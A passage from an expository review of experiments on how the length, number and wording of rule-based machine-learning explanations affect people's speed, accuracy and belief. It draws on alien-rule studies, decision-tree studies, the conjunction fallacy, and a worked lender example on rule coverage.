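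A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary it is written in. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) point out that "red or square, but not both" takes four conditions in ordinary logic, but only two if "exactly one of" is a basic connective. They taught people more than 100 concepts, compared their learning curves with those that different vocabularies would produce, and found that people behaved as if they had a rich, partly redundant set of connectives. A shorter formula in "and", "or" and "not" is therefore not always simpler for a person. "At least two of the three good points" may well be easier to remember than its five-condition formula, or than the three rules a rule set would need.

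### Learning a rule and reading one

Readers of a rule-based explanation have an easier task than participants in most of these experiments because they don't have to discover the rule. In Goodman and colleagues' model, length is a handicap because the learner doesn't know which rule is correct, a reason that doesn't apply when the rule is stated. Feldman's participants also had to answer from memory, after at most 20 seconds of study.

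The results therefore apply most directly to a new clerk who learns the lender's policy from past decisions. They apply much less to someone who checks an applicant against a printed list, a task that experimenters have studied separately by giving people written rules. The shortest formula matters again when readers have to describe the whole policy, because they must notice that "high income and a clean record" and "high income and a missed payment" together mean "high income".

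Goodwin and Johnson-Laird observe that people acquire many concepts, perhaps most, from descriptions, and they list the interpretation of descriptions as an open problem. They also found that people can misread even a very short description. When asked which objects fit "it's red and it's square, or else it's red", most people listed a red square. But "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true, and both are true of a red square. Only red objects that are not square fit the description.

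## How do rule length and the number of rules affect people's speed and accuracy?

Adding rules should make more work for a reader than lengthening the existing ones. Suppose again that each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. A clerk then needs 4/3 checks on average to reject a rule with two conditions. To refuse an applicant, the clerk has to reject all three of the lender's rules, which takes about 4 checks. The lender could double the total to twelve conditions in two ways. Lengthening each rule to four conditions would raise a refusal to about 5.2 checks, while keeping the rules short and increasing their number to six would raise it to 8.

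This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because readers skim, reread and make mistakes. Several research groups have measured how larger rule sets and longer rules affect people's speed and accuracy.

### Adding lines to a rule set

Researchers at Harvard and Google ran two series of experiments with rules about imaginary aliens. In the first, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants only checked whether a recommended meal or medicine followed from the rules. The researchers recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 452 after excluding mainly those who failed the practice questions. In the second, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, kept 367, and added forward simulation and a counterfactual task. The rules stayed on the screen throughout.

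In a typical line, an alien who is either calm or nodding in sunny weather wants either spices or both vegetables and grains. The condition contains an "or", so one line can hold several rules in the strict sense.

Each series varied three kinds of complexity in separate experiments. One experiment varied the size of the rule set, using 2, 6 or 10 lines in the first series and 2, 5 or 10 in the second, with either two or five terms on the output side of each line. Another introduced new concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines would use that word. The last varied how often the alien's own characteristics appeared in the rules. The table gives the estimated extra seconds that people who answered correctly took for each addition.

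| One more … | Narayanan and colleagues, recipes | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, recipes | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| output term | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| defined concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| repetition of the alien's characteristics | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added 26 to 30 seconds in the first series, but only 8 or 9 in the second.

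The effect of extra lines in the second series is also less certain than the table suggests. Lage and colleagues tested many effects at once, so they used a stricter threshold for significance, about p = 0.0008 if it covers all 66 effects in their tables. The effect is well below that threshold with medicines (p = 0.00001) but above it with recipes (p = 0.003). The text of the paper states the reverse, that the number of lines mattered significantly only for recipes. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the same work, has the same mismatch. The tables are the better guide because they contain the estimates themselves.

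In the second series, people were not significantly less accurate with larger sets, longer outputs, more concepts or more repetition. In the first series, accuracy fell as the number of lines grew, but only the result for medicines remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy for medicines was higher with more concepts, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder question sometimes makes people think more slowly and carefully.

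The instructions probably partly explain why longer rule sets did not affect accuracy. Both groups of researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take more time over a longer set. When Lage and colleagues imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower because participants guessed rather than give no answer. They also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing practice questions, to keep people who could already handle basic logic. The finding therefore applies to careful people with some aptitude for the task and plenty of time. Someone in a hurry might well make more mistakes with ten lines than with two.

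### Lines a reader can skip

Participants probably skipped most of the extra lines, because one second is very little time to read a line with several conditions and work out whether it applies. The researchers had coloured the conditions blue, which made it easy to look for the words that described the alien. In the second series, they also made each of these words appear equally often in every set, so the alien's characteristics appeared no more often in a ten-line set than in a two-line one. This may be why an extra line added so much less time than in the first series, although the tasks also differed.

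Each newly defined concept added about six seconds in the second series, roughly five times as much as an ordinary line, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer. In both series, people answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the researchers wrote out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied than when they defined "windy" on a separate line. Lage and colleagues had expected naming the concepts to help, and they suggest that people may prefer to resolve an answer in one long line rather than two short ones.

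So the time an extra rule takes depends on whether the reader has to use it, and one second is not a general estimate. Answering the alien questions mostly required finding the lines that applied, so the results provide little evidence about refusals, where the clerk has to reject every rule.

These experiments also provide little evidence about rule length. Lage and colleagues lengthened the output side of the lines because people could scan the conditions for relevant words but had to work through the whole output. The lender's rules, by contrast, have a one-word outcome and all their length in the conditions. In early trials, the researchers varied the number of "ands" and "ors" in the conditions. They found no significant difference between the effects of the two, and focused on other factors in the main experiments.

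### Longer paths through a tree

Studies of decision trees provide some evidence on rule length, because a deeper end point has a longer path and usually a longer rule. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) collected answers from 69 people to 98 questions, many about trees with 3 to 11 end points. They measured how quickly and correctly people did four kinds of task: classifying a case, explaining a classification, validating a tree and discovering something from it. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest end point needed to answer the question, which ranged from one to seven. A large tree can therefore be quick to use if the answer lies near the top.

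Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the steps a reader must take. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a weighted sum and a small neural network, all learned from artificial data. For each one, they predicted the model's output for a given input, then predicted it again after the researchers slightly changed one of the input values.

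| | First input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Weighted sum | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy in the first two columns. For the trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. By the researchers' count, each branch adds three operations, so an input that reaches an end point five levels down takes 17 operations and one that reaches an end point ten levels down takes 32. They saw no clear trend for the other two kinds of model, but those models covered a narrower range of sizes.

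A path can have more steps than the corresponding rule has conditions. The tree with paths of five and ten levels uses only two features, so a ten-step path tests the same features repeatedly. The equivalent rule needs at most four conditions, a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so participants did more work with the tree than the rule would have required. The longer paths may also have come from trees that were larger and harder to read in other ways. Slack and colleagues therefore show that long paths are harder to follow, but they do not isolate the effect of extra conditions.

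Bin Rawshan and colleagues made a smaller change. Some of their participants saw a tree two or three levels deep, so each rule had at most two or three conditions. Others saw a weighted sum with three or six weights, or a mixture of trees and weights. The size of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that size is harmless, because the deeper tree added only one condition to a path, and dividing 340 people among two datasets, three kinds of explanation and two sizes leaves fewer than 30 in each group. The researchers had also screened out 300 other people who failed a comprehension check.

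Different measures of size, such as the number of questions in a decision tree or the average length of its paths, may also suit different datasets. Lage and others found hints of this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, where they used people's performance to help choose between models, including decision trees.

### Removing conditions from a rule

A more direct test of length is to remove conditions from a conjunction and see whether people do better. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, did this with made-up rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples that fitted the rule, each with an explanation. The full explanation for one cactus was that it grows slowly because it is short, is not leaf-shaped, and has many arms, few spines, a thick stem and flowers.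 Participants then judged six new specimens without any explanation in view.

To simplify the explanations, the researchers removed conditions that did not help tell the specimens apart. If every flower in the study has spiky leaves, a rule for these flowers does not need to mention the leaves. They also merged values that had the same effect, so "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". One group of participants saw the full explanations, another saw them with conditions removed, a third with values merged, and a fourth with both changes.

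Removing conditions did not significantly improve accuracy, but merging values did, whether or not the researchers also removed conditions. People answered significantly faster with both changes than with the full explanations or with merging alone. Saribatur and colleagues credit the removal of conditions for this gain because merging alone did not make people faster, but they report no significant gain in speed from removal alone.

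The group that saw only the shorter rules had 15 members, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. (The paper reports 99 participants in total, but its four groups add up to 97.) The researchers suggest that the original explanations may already have been simple enough for people to use. Merging probably helped for a reason unrelated to length. Someone who reads that a flower has a scent because, among other things, it lives in water can't tell whether mud would do as well. Changing "water" to "water or mud" made the rule more useful because readers could then see that either would do.

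People often prefer shorter explanations, but this does not mean they use them better. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of why a computer had scheduled a meeting at a certain time. Length was measured by how many of people's preferences the explanation mentioned. Participants tended to favour an explanation with two preferences over one with three, and favoured it much more strongly over one with four. These explanations were not classification rules. The comparison also measured only what people liked, so it does not show that shorter explanations would help anyone predict the next meeting more accurately.

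### Why rules are harder to recall than to read

Hiding the rules had a much clearer effect than making them longer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants predicted the neural network's output much less accurately when they could no longer see the tree. With the mushroom tree in view, they scored 78.7 per cent. Following the tree perfectly would have given them only 90 per cent, because the researchers chose cases so that the tree agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time.

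People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. On the mushroom data, this may partly be because their scores had less room to fall, since they averaged only 65.6 per cent with the weights in view. But on the wine data they scored 72.3 per cent from memory, significantly better than the 63.9 per cent of people who had learned rules.

To explain the difference, the researchers built CoXAM, a simulation of a person's memory and reasoning, based partly on interviews with 24 students who thought aloud as they worked. CoXAM stores a tree as separate memories. Each question requires three: its feature, its threshold, and where the chosen branch leads. The outcome at the end of the path requires one more, so recalling a path with d questions takes 3d + 1 memories, or seven for two questions and ten for three.

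How easily a memory comes to mind depends on its activation:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − mismatches + noise

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each earlier use of the memory, and mismatches are ways in which the memory differs from what the person is trying to recall. If the activation is too low, the person can't retrieve the memory. Frequent and recent use raises the activation, and a use four times as long ago counts half as much. People get little practice with a branch that few cases reach, so it should be easy to forget.

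When a person has to recall a series of items, one error can make the later steps wrong. Suppose a person recalls each item correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of recalling a whole path is then about 70 per cent for two questions, which require seven items (0.95⁷), and about 60 per cent for three, which require ten (0.95¹⁰). A mistake at the top of the tree is especially serious because it can send the reader down the wrong branch. Similar thresholds are also easy to confuse. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72.

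Mistakes matter less with weights than with rules, because an error in one weight shifts the total a little and often leaves the prediction unchanged. Each feature has one weight, and a person who forgets its exact size may still remember which outcome a high value favours. Many of the students reasoned this way, without multiplying anything, and corrected their impressions when they learned the right answers.

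The account is plausible, and the simulation's accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with people's across 12 experimental conditions. But the researchers adjusted several of its settings to match each participant, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The simulation also seems to imply that people should recall deeper trees less well, which the study did not detect. This is not a serious conflict. If people guess whenever recall fails, the figures above give 85 per cent agreement with the smaller tree and 80 per cent with the larger, a difference that groups of this size could easily miss.

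A clerk who applies the lender's policy from memory has the same difficulty, although the policy is not a tree. It helps little to remember that savings matter if the clerk forgets that they count only alongside two years in the job. A printed copy of the rules may help the clerk more than shortening one of them.

### Changing the question

In the alien experiments, the type of question mattered more than the number of lines. Lage and colleagues' participants took longer to answer a counterfactual question than to make a prediction, by 14 seconds with recipes and 21 seconds with medicines. Based on the estimated time added by each extra line, that is equivalent to adding about 14 and 18 lines, respectively. Participants were also less accurate on counterfactuals, and the estimates imply that someone with a 90 per cent chance of getting a prediction right would have a 62 to 69 per cent chance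 on a counterfactual. Participants probably worked through the rules twice, once for each version of the facts, and compared the results.

Slack and colleagues asked a similar-sounding question about a changed input, but their participants were just as accurate on it as on the first prediction, at least with trees. They had to make another prediction, this time for the new input, and their work on the first input could help them.

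Bin Rawshan and colleagues' counterfactual task was harder because participants had to find the change themselves. On the wine data, people who had learned weights succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 26.8 per cent for people who had learned rules. The groups did not differ significantly on the mushroom data. People who used rules may have done worse on the wine data because they made smaller changes, perhaps just enough to cross a threshold in a tree whose thresholds matched the network's poorly. In the simulation, people who had learned rules also repeated a change from an earlier case in about 43 per cent of trials, a quick method that often fails.

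All three groups of researchers asked about one case at a time, as did Saribatur and colleagues when they showed participants new plants and mushrooms. None of these four experiments asked participants to describe all the cases with a given outcome. Slack and colleagues explicitly distinguish understanding a model's result for one input from understanding the whole model, and they test only the first. Piltaver and colleagues went somewhat further by asking participants to validate a tree and to discover something from it, since these tasks need not concern a single case.

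At least one experiment required people to consider whole models. Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Huysmans and others asked business students to classify cases, check statements against a model and decide whether two models were equivalent, which means being sure that they agree on every possible case. Larger models made the students' answers slower and less accurate. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec also asked people to describe whole groups of patients, but did not test how the descriptions change as a rule set grows. The effect of an extra rule is therefore much better documented for a clerk deciding one loan application than for someone trying to work out which applicants the lender refuses.

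## What besides length decides whether a rule is understood and believed?

Most programs that learn rules from data favour short ones, and readers find longer paths through a decision tree harder to follow. But people may apply a rule correctly without believing it, or believe a rule they have misread. Fürnkranz and colleagues doubted that shorter rules are more believable, so they showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible.

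### Short rules against long ones

The researchers used 158 pairs of rules learned from data on traffic accidents by country, quality of living in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. In one pair, the short rule predicted that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule predicted the same if the mushroom has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. In most pairs, the two rules had similar precision and covered a similar number of cases, so neither was clearly the better predictor.

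The participants were online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who earned seven cents per judgement. They answered on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The researchers chose topics that most people understand but few could verify, so participants had to rely on common sense. The five experiments used 2,958 judgements from 390 people, and the comparison of rule lengths used 1,002 of these judgements.

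| Topic | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation between length and plausibility | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if people tended to prefer the longer rule. They did not significantly prefer the shorter rule on any topic. The evidence that they prefer longer rules is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the analysis treats every judgement as independent. All 250 judgements about mushrooms came from 84 people looking at the same ten pairs of rules, so a few unusually convincing long rules could account for much of the correlation.

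Older studies, summarised by Fürnkranz and colleagues, gave mixed results on whether people favour shorter explanations. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models learned from two datasets. The students found larger models more comprehensible on employment data, a subject they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller models for prescribing contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that weighed every feature for or against the diagnosis.

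One reason for such preferences is that people want different things from a rule. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants at a zoo, but it leaves out that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears, which someone who had never seen one would want to know. Michalski called rules that distinguish a class from others discriminative, and rules that describe what its members are like characteristic. Programs that learn rules usually search for discriminative ones, so their output will have too little detail for a reader who wants a description.

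### Reading "and" as adding groups together

Some people may also prefer longer rules because they misread the word "and". In everyday English, "she invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Someone who reads the lender's income rule this way will think it covers everyone with a high income plus everyone with a clean record, which is 48 of the 64 possible kinds of applicant. The rule actually covers 16. Adding a third condition, high savings, cuts the true number to 8 but raises the number under the misreading to 56, so each extra condition seems to this reader to make the rule apply to more people.

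People misread "and" fairly often. Kliegr and colleagues describe experiments in which Hertwig and others asked people to shade a diagram of two overlapping circles to show what they understood "and" to mean. About a quarter shaded both circles entirely instead of just the overlap.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether this explained their results. They repeated the experiment with new participants on the two topics where people had preferred longer rules, and added questions about "and" to the entry quiz. In each question, one rule had conditions that exclude each other, so it could never apply, and participants had to prefer the other rule. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for quality of living and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for quality of living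 and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms.

The result for quality of living is what we would expect if misreading had caused the preference. However, the harder quiz also excluded people who understood "and" but didn't notice that the conditions clashed, so the remaining participants may have been more careful. The drop for mushrooms is small enough to be due to chance, and the remaining preference needs another explanation.

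Better wording might help a little. Kliegr and colleagues suggest joining whole statements, as in "the applicant's income is high and the applicant's record is clean", because "and" is less ambiguous between statements than between groups of people. But the participants who failed the quiz had already read in the rules that the conditions must hold "simultaneously".

### The Linda problem

People also misjudge the probability of conjunctions, an error psychologists have studied since the 1980s. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent of participants chose the second option.

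It can't be more probable. Imagine 100 women who fit the description, of whom 5 are bank tellers, 90 are active feminists and 4 are both. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5 per cent, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4 per cent. Whatever numbers we choose,

P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller),

because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Choosing the second option is known as the conjunction fallacy.

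Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Another explanation is that people average the two probabilities when they should estimate the overlap. In the example, the average of 5 and 90 per cent is 47.5 per cent, but the overlap can be at most 5 per cent. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple averaging accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in people's estimates for conjunctions.

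A third possibility is that people read "and" as adding the groups together. The second option would then cover 5 + 90 − 4 = 91 of the 100 women, and choosing it would be correct. But if only about a quarter of people read "and" this way, it can't be the main reason 85 per cent chose that option.

How often people commit the fallacy also depends on how researchers run the experiment. In one study, paying people for correct answers reduced the share who made the mistake from 58 to 33 per cent. Other researchers reduced the share by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities.

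Kliegr and colleagues apply the averaging account to rules. Suppose each condition holds in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others. Two conditions then hold together in 0.8² = 64 per cent of cases, and three in 0.8³ = 51 per cent. A reader who averages would estimate 80 per cent for both rules, and so would overestimate the coverage of long rules.

The comparison with the Linda problem is limited because people there judge how likely it is that the conditions hold, while a rule's plausibility mostly depends on how likely the outcome is once they do. Adding a condition can raise the second probability but not the first. Suppose 240 of 300 past borrowers with high incomes repaid (80 per cent), and 180 of the 200 who also had clean records did (90 per cent). The longer rule covers fewer people but predicts repayment better, so it isn't a mistake to find it more plausible. In the experiments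 on plausibility, the paired rules had similar precision, so the extra conditions usually gave no such advantage.

### What makes a condition convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other participants how relevant individual features and conditions seemed. For quality of living, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition scored higher (a correlation of 0.31). For mushrooms, they also tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant feature scored higher (0.27), but were slightly less likely to prefer rules whose features were more relevant on average (−0.11). A single convincing condition may be enough to make people accept a rule. This could be another reason why people like long rules, since they are more likely to include a condition that seems relevant.

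The relevance of features made no difference for rules about traffic accidents. Many conditions in these rules were odd groupings of countries. One rule predicted a low risk of accidents for places that are both "States And Territories Established In 2006" and Serbo-Croatian-speaking. Such groupings can predict accident risk well without affecting road safety.

Rules also seem more convincing when their conditions belong together. Fürnkranz and colleagues recall from an earlier user study that people readily accepted a rule about cities that had been European capitals of culture and had many book publishers. A rule that combined the same title with the number of airlines founded in the city seemed less plausible. They give no figures for this effect. In separate work, some of them changed a rule learner to favour conditions with related meanings, which did not significantly reduce its accuracy.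 When many features divide the data in nearly the same way, the program can choose a combination that makes sense to people. For example, latitude, longitude, population and area can each help to separate mainland France from its overseas departments.

Familiarity is a less certain influence. When people guess which of two cities is larger, they usually pick the one they have heard of. Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for a similar effect with rules, measuring a condition's familiarity by its prominence in the network of links between Wikipedia articles. They found no significant relationship with plausibility, but an article's links only roughly indicate whether a particular reader will recognise its subject.

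People also pay too little attention to the number of cases behind a rule. One pair of rules in the film experiment shows why this matters. The first predicted that English-language films are rated as bad, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52 per cent. The second added that the film came out in 2010, which left 55 films, of which 29 were bad, or 53 per cent. If we treat the films as random samples, the approximate margin of error for a proportion p in n cases is

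2 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second. The second rule's lead of one point therefore means nothing.

When the researchers showed participants these figures, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher precision (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of cases had no significant effect (−0.08). Precision had made no difference to people who did not see the figures. Since longer rules tend to cover fewer cases but fit them more closely, showing precision may lead readers to prefer long rules that are supported by little evidence. Participants ignored the sample size even though they saw the counts written out in full, as Kliegr and colleagues recommend ("80 of 100 films" instead of "80 per cent").

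Their review covers twenty biases, but they acknowledge that most of the results come from general psychology and still need testing on rules. For example, about 75 per cent of people who read a letter describing snowy mountains and clean streets mistakenly thought the writer was more likely to be in Switzerland than in Europe. Readers might likewise prefer a rule about Switzerland to an equally good rule about Europe that covers more cases, but the review cites no experiment with rules that shows this.

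| Possible influence on readers | Tested on learned rules? |
|---|---|
| Reading "and" as adding groups together | Yes. Screening for it removed the preference for longer rules on one topic out of two |
| One condition that seems relevant | Yes. It mattered for quality of living and mushrooms |
| Ignoring the number of cases | Yes, but only with films |
| Familiar conditions | Yes, with an indirect measure and no significant result |
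| Averaging probabilities | No, carried over from psychology |
| Preferring specific categories to general ones | No, carried over from psychology |

### Short rules about features nobody can read

All these experiments used features that people have words for, but many modern models use features that have no names. A reader may learn almost nothing from a rule about such features, even if the rule is very short.

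An image classifier might use the rule "if pixel 4,812 is brighter than 140 and pixel 9,077 is darker than 60, the picture shows a cat". As with the rule about gene activity, anyone with the numbers can check the two conditions. But even an expert couldn't tell whether this rule is sensible, since no single pixel has anything to do with cats. The reader also can't picture which images satisfy the rule, because countless photographs of cats, cars and kitchens do.

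Rules that use embeddings are harder to check. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a word, image or person, and a single number in the list usually has no agreed meaning. If a rule requires the 212th number to be above 0.3, the reader can't tell whether an applicant or picture meets it just by looking, and has to use a computer to get the value.

Engineers can try to solve this by naming learned features, but a rule is then only as clear as the names are accurate. If a feature labelled "formal tone" also responds to legal citations, a reader of the rule "formal tone and a short document, so approve" will understand a different rule from the one the model applies. If each label is right in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, the reader will judge both conditions of a two-condition rule correctly in 81 per cent of cases, and all four conditions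 of a four-condition rule in 66 per cent. Inaccurate names therefore cause more errors in longer rules, but a four-condition rule whose features are correctly named avoids the problem.

A longer rule in familiar terms can therefore be clearer than a short one. A bank could replace "high income, no missed payments, high savings and two years in the job" with "stability index above 0.7". The new rule has one condition instead of four, but the four are now hidden from the applicant in the formula for the index. Even a short rule in familiar words is unhelpful if its conditions are hard to apply. Few drivers would want the compact route directions that Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which the driver takes every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents.

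Experiments offer less support than we might expect for the idea that meaningful names make rules easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Schmid and others in which people answered questions about a family tree using logical definitions of relations such as "grandfather". People were not consistently faster when the relations had meaningful names. However, they could presumably work out what a relation meant from its definition, which a reader usually can't do for one dimension of an embedding.

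### Conviction without understanding

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured belief and understanding separately. Their participants imagined that they had diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system on whether to inject more or less insulin than usual. One group saw the advice with a rule, another with examples of similar situations, and a third with no explanation. In the paper's illustration of a rule, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30.

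In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people who had seen no explanation. But they did not predict the advice significantly better. Across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007). With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in prediction. Even so, the near-zero correlation is a reason not to measure understanding by asking people whether they understand.

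In the second experiment, another 45 people learned from feedback that the system was wrong a third of the time, then made 30 decisions while seeing its advice. People who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice "even when incorrect". Their measure doesn't show this directly, because it counts all the advice people followed, right or wrong. But there were only two possible decisions, so following an extra piece of good advice adds a correct decision and following an extra piece of bad advice removes one. If the number of correct decisions had stayed the same, half of the additional advice people followed would have been wrong. The number rose slightly, which implies that a little less than half was wrong. The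 evidence that rules persuaded people at all is fragile, though, because the result was only just significant (p = 0.049) after the researchers excluded one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

A later, larger experiment did not find the effect. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, most of them with the help of a model that was right in five cases out of eight. Some participants also saw a rule for each prediction, along with its precision and coverage. They report that the rules had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the model or made the right decision. Overall, people agreed with wrong predictions 72 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the application. These figures combine people who saw different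 explanations or none, so they are not evidence against rules in particular. Some participants may also have reached the same wrong answer on their own.

Other kinds of explanation carry a similar risk. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and could then switch to an AI system's suggestion. Among participants who had no experience of AI and saw a written explanation, 76.7 per cent switched when the system was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. Written explanations did less harm in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them, but there was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

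Rules may be less persuasive than some other kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano summarise an earlier stock-trading study in which people relied too much on a confident but mistaken system, and more so when it gave examples than rules.

### The case for short rules

None of this removes the main reasons for keeping rules short. A short rule takes less effort to read, and a single counterexample is easier to find for a rule that applies to many cases. Short rules are also less likely to fit the data by luck, because there are fewer of them to try. With the lender's six yes/no facts, the number of possible conjunctions of k conditions is

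C(6, k) × 2ᵏ,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k facts out of six. This gives 12 conjunctions with one condition, 60 with two and 160 with three. A program that searches all the three-condition rules has many more chances to find one that matches past borrowers by accident. The danger is much greater with the 679 features in the data on quality of living.

Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that programs need a preference for simplicity to avoid such accidents, but their experiments cast doubt on the claim that people find shorter rules more believable. They asked people which rule they preferred and didn't test whether anyone could use it. On one topic, the preference for longer rules disappeared among people who had passed a test on the word "and", so lengthening rules to please readers might partly exploit a misunderstanding. The experiments included no experts, who might want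 longer rules for better reasons.

Whether a short or a long rule is better also depends on what the reader wants to do. Fürnkranz and colleagues show two lists of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms. The first rule in one list has a single condition, a foul smell, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first rule in the other list covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and again no edible ones, but it requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The smell rule is more useful to someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom. The longer rule describes more fully what many poisonous mushrooms look like, and Fürnkranz and colleagues find it more convincing.

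A designer can make a short rule more plausible without adding conditions to it. Gamberger and Lavrač left their learned rules unchanged and listed "supporting factors" beside them, which are other features that differ strongly between the groups. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. The reader still has only a few conditions to check, as long as the display makes clear that the supporting factors are not conditions.

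## What changes when many rules are combined?

A clerk can understand and believe each of the lender's three approval rules without knowing how many people the lender approves or how often it is wrong. Both figures depend on which applicants meet more than one rule, and no single rule contains that information. There are only 64 kinds of applicant, so we can work out exactly what happens when we join the rules with "or".

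### Coverage does not add up

Each of the lender's rules covers 16 of the 64 kinds of applicant. These figures add up to 48, but the total counts some kinds more than once. Any two rules together fix four of the six facts, which leaves 4 kinds of applicant who satisfy both, and there are three pairs of rules. But subtracting 4 for each pair completely removes the one kind of applicant who satisfies all three rules, so we have to add it back:

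48 − 12 + 1 = 37

The income rule covers 16 kinds of case, the savings rule adds 12 new ones and the guarantor rule adds only 9, although each rule looks equally broad on its own.

The total coverage depends on how much the three rules overlap as well as on how many applicants each one covers. Three rules that each cover a quarter of applicants could together cover anywhere from a quarter, if they all pick out the same people, to three quarters, if they have nobody in common. The lender's figure of 37 in 64, or 58 per cent, is based on the assumption that all kinds of applicant are equally common. If people with high incomes and clean records also tend to have high savings and steady jobs, the first two rules will overlap more and the total will be lower.

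Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, measure the overlap between two rules by their Jaccard distance,

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of cases the rules cover. The distance is 1 if they share no cases and 0 if they cover exactly the same ones. The income and savings rules share 4 of the 28 kinds that they cover between them, so their distance is 6/7, or about 0.86. Even a full list of these distances would not give the total coverage of three or more rules, because it leaves out how many cases satisfy three rules at once. An exact count for ten rules can require the size of 1,023 different groups, one for each rule and each possible combination of rules.

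Adding up the coverages of individual rules also becomes a less accurate way to estimate their combined coverage as the number of rules grows. Suppose ten rules have three conditions each, and every condition tests a different yes/no feature. Each rule covers one eighth of the possible cases, so the coverages add up to 125 per cent, but together the rules cover 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74 per cent.

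### Precision is not inherited

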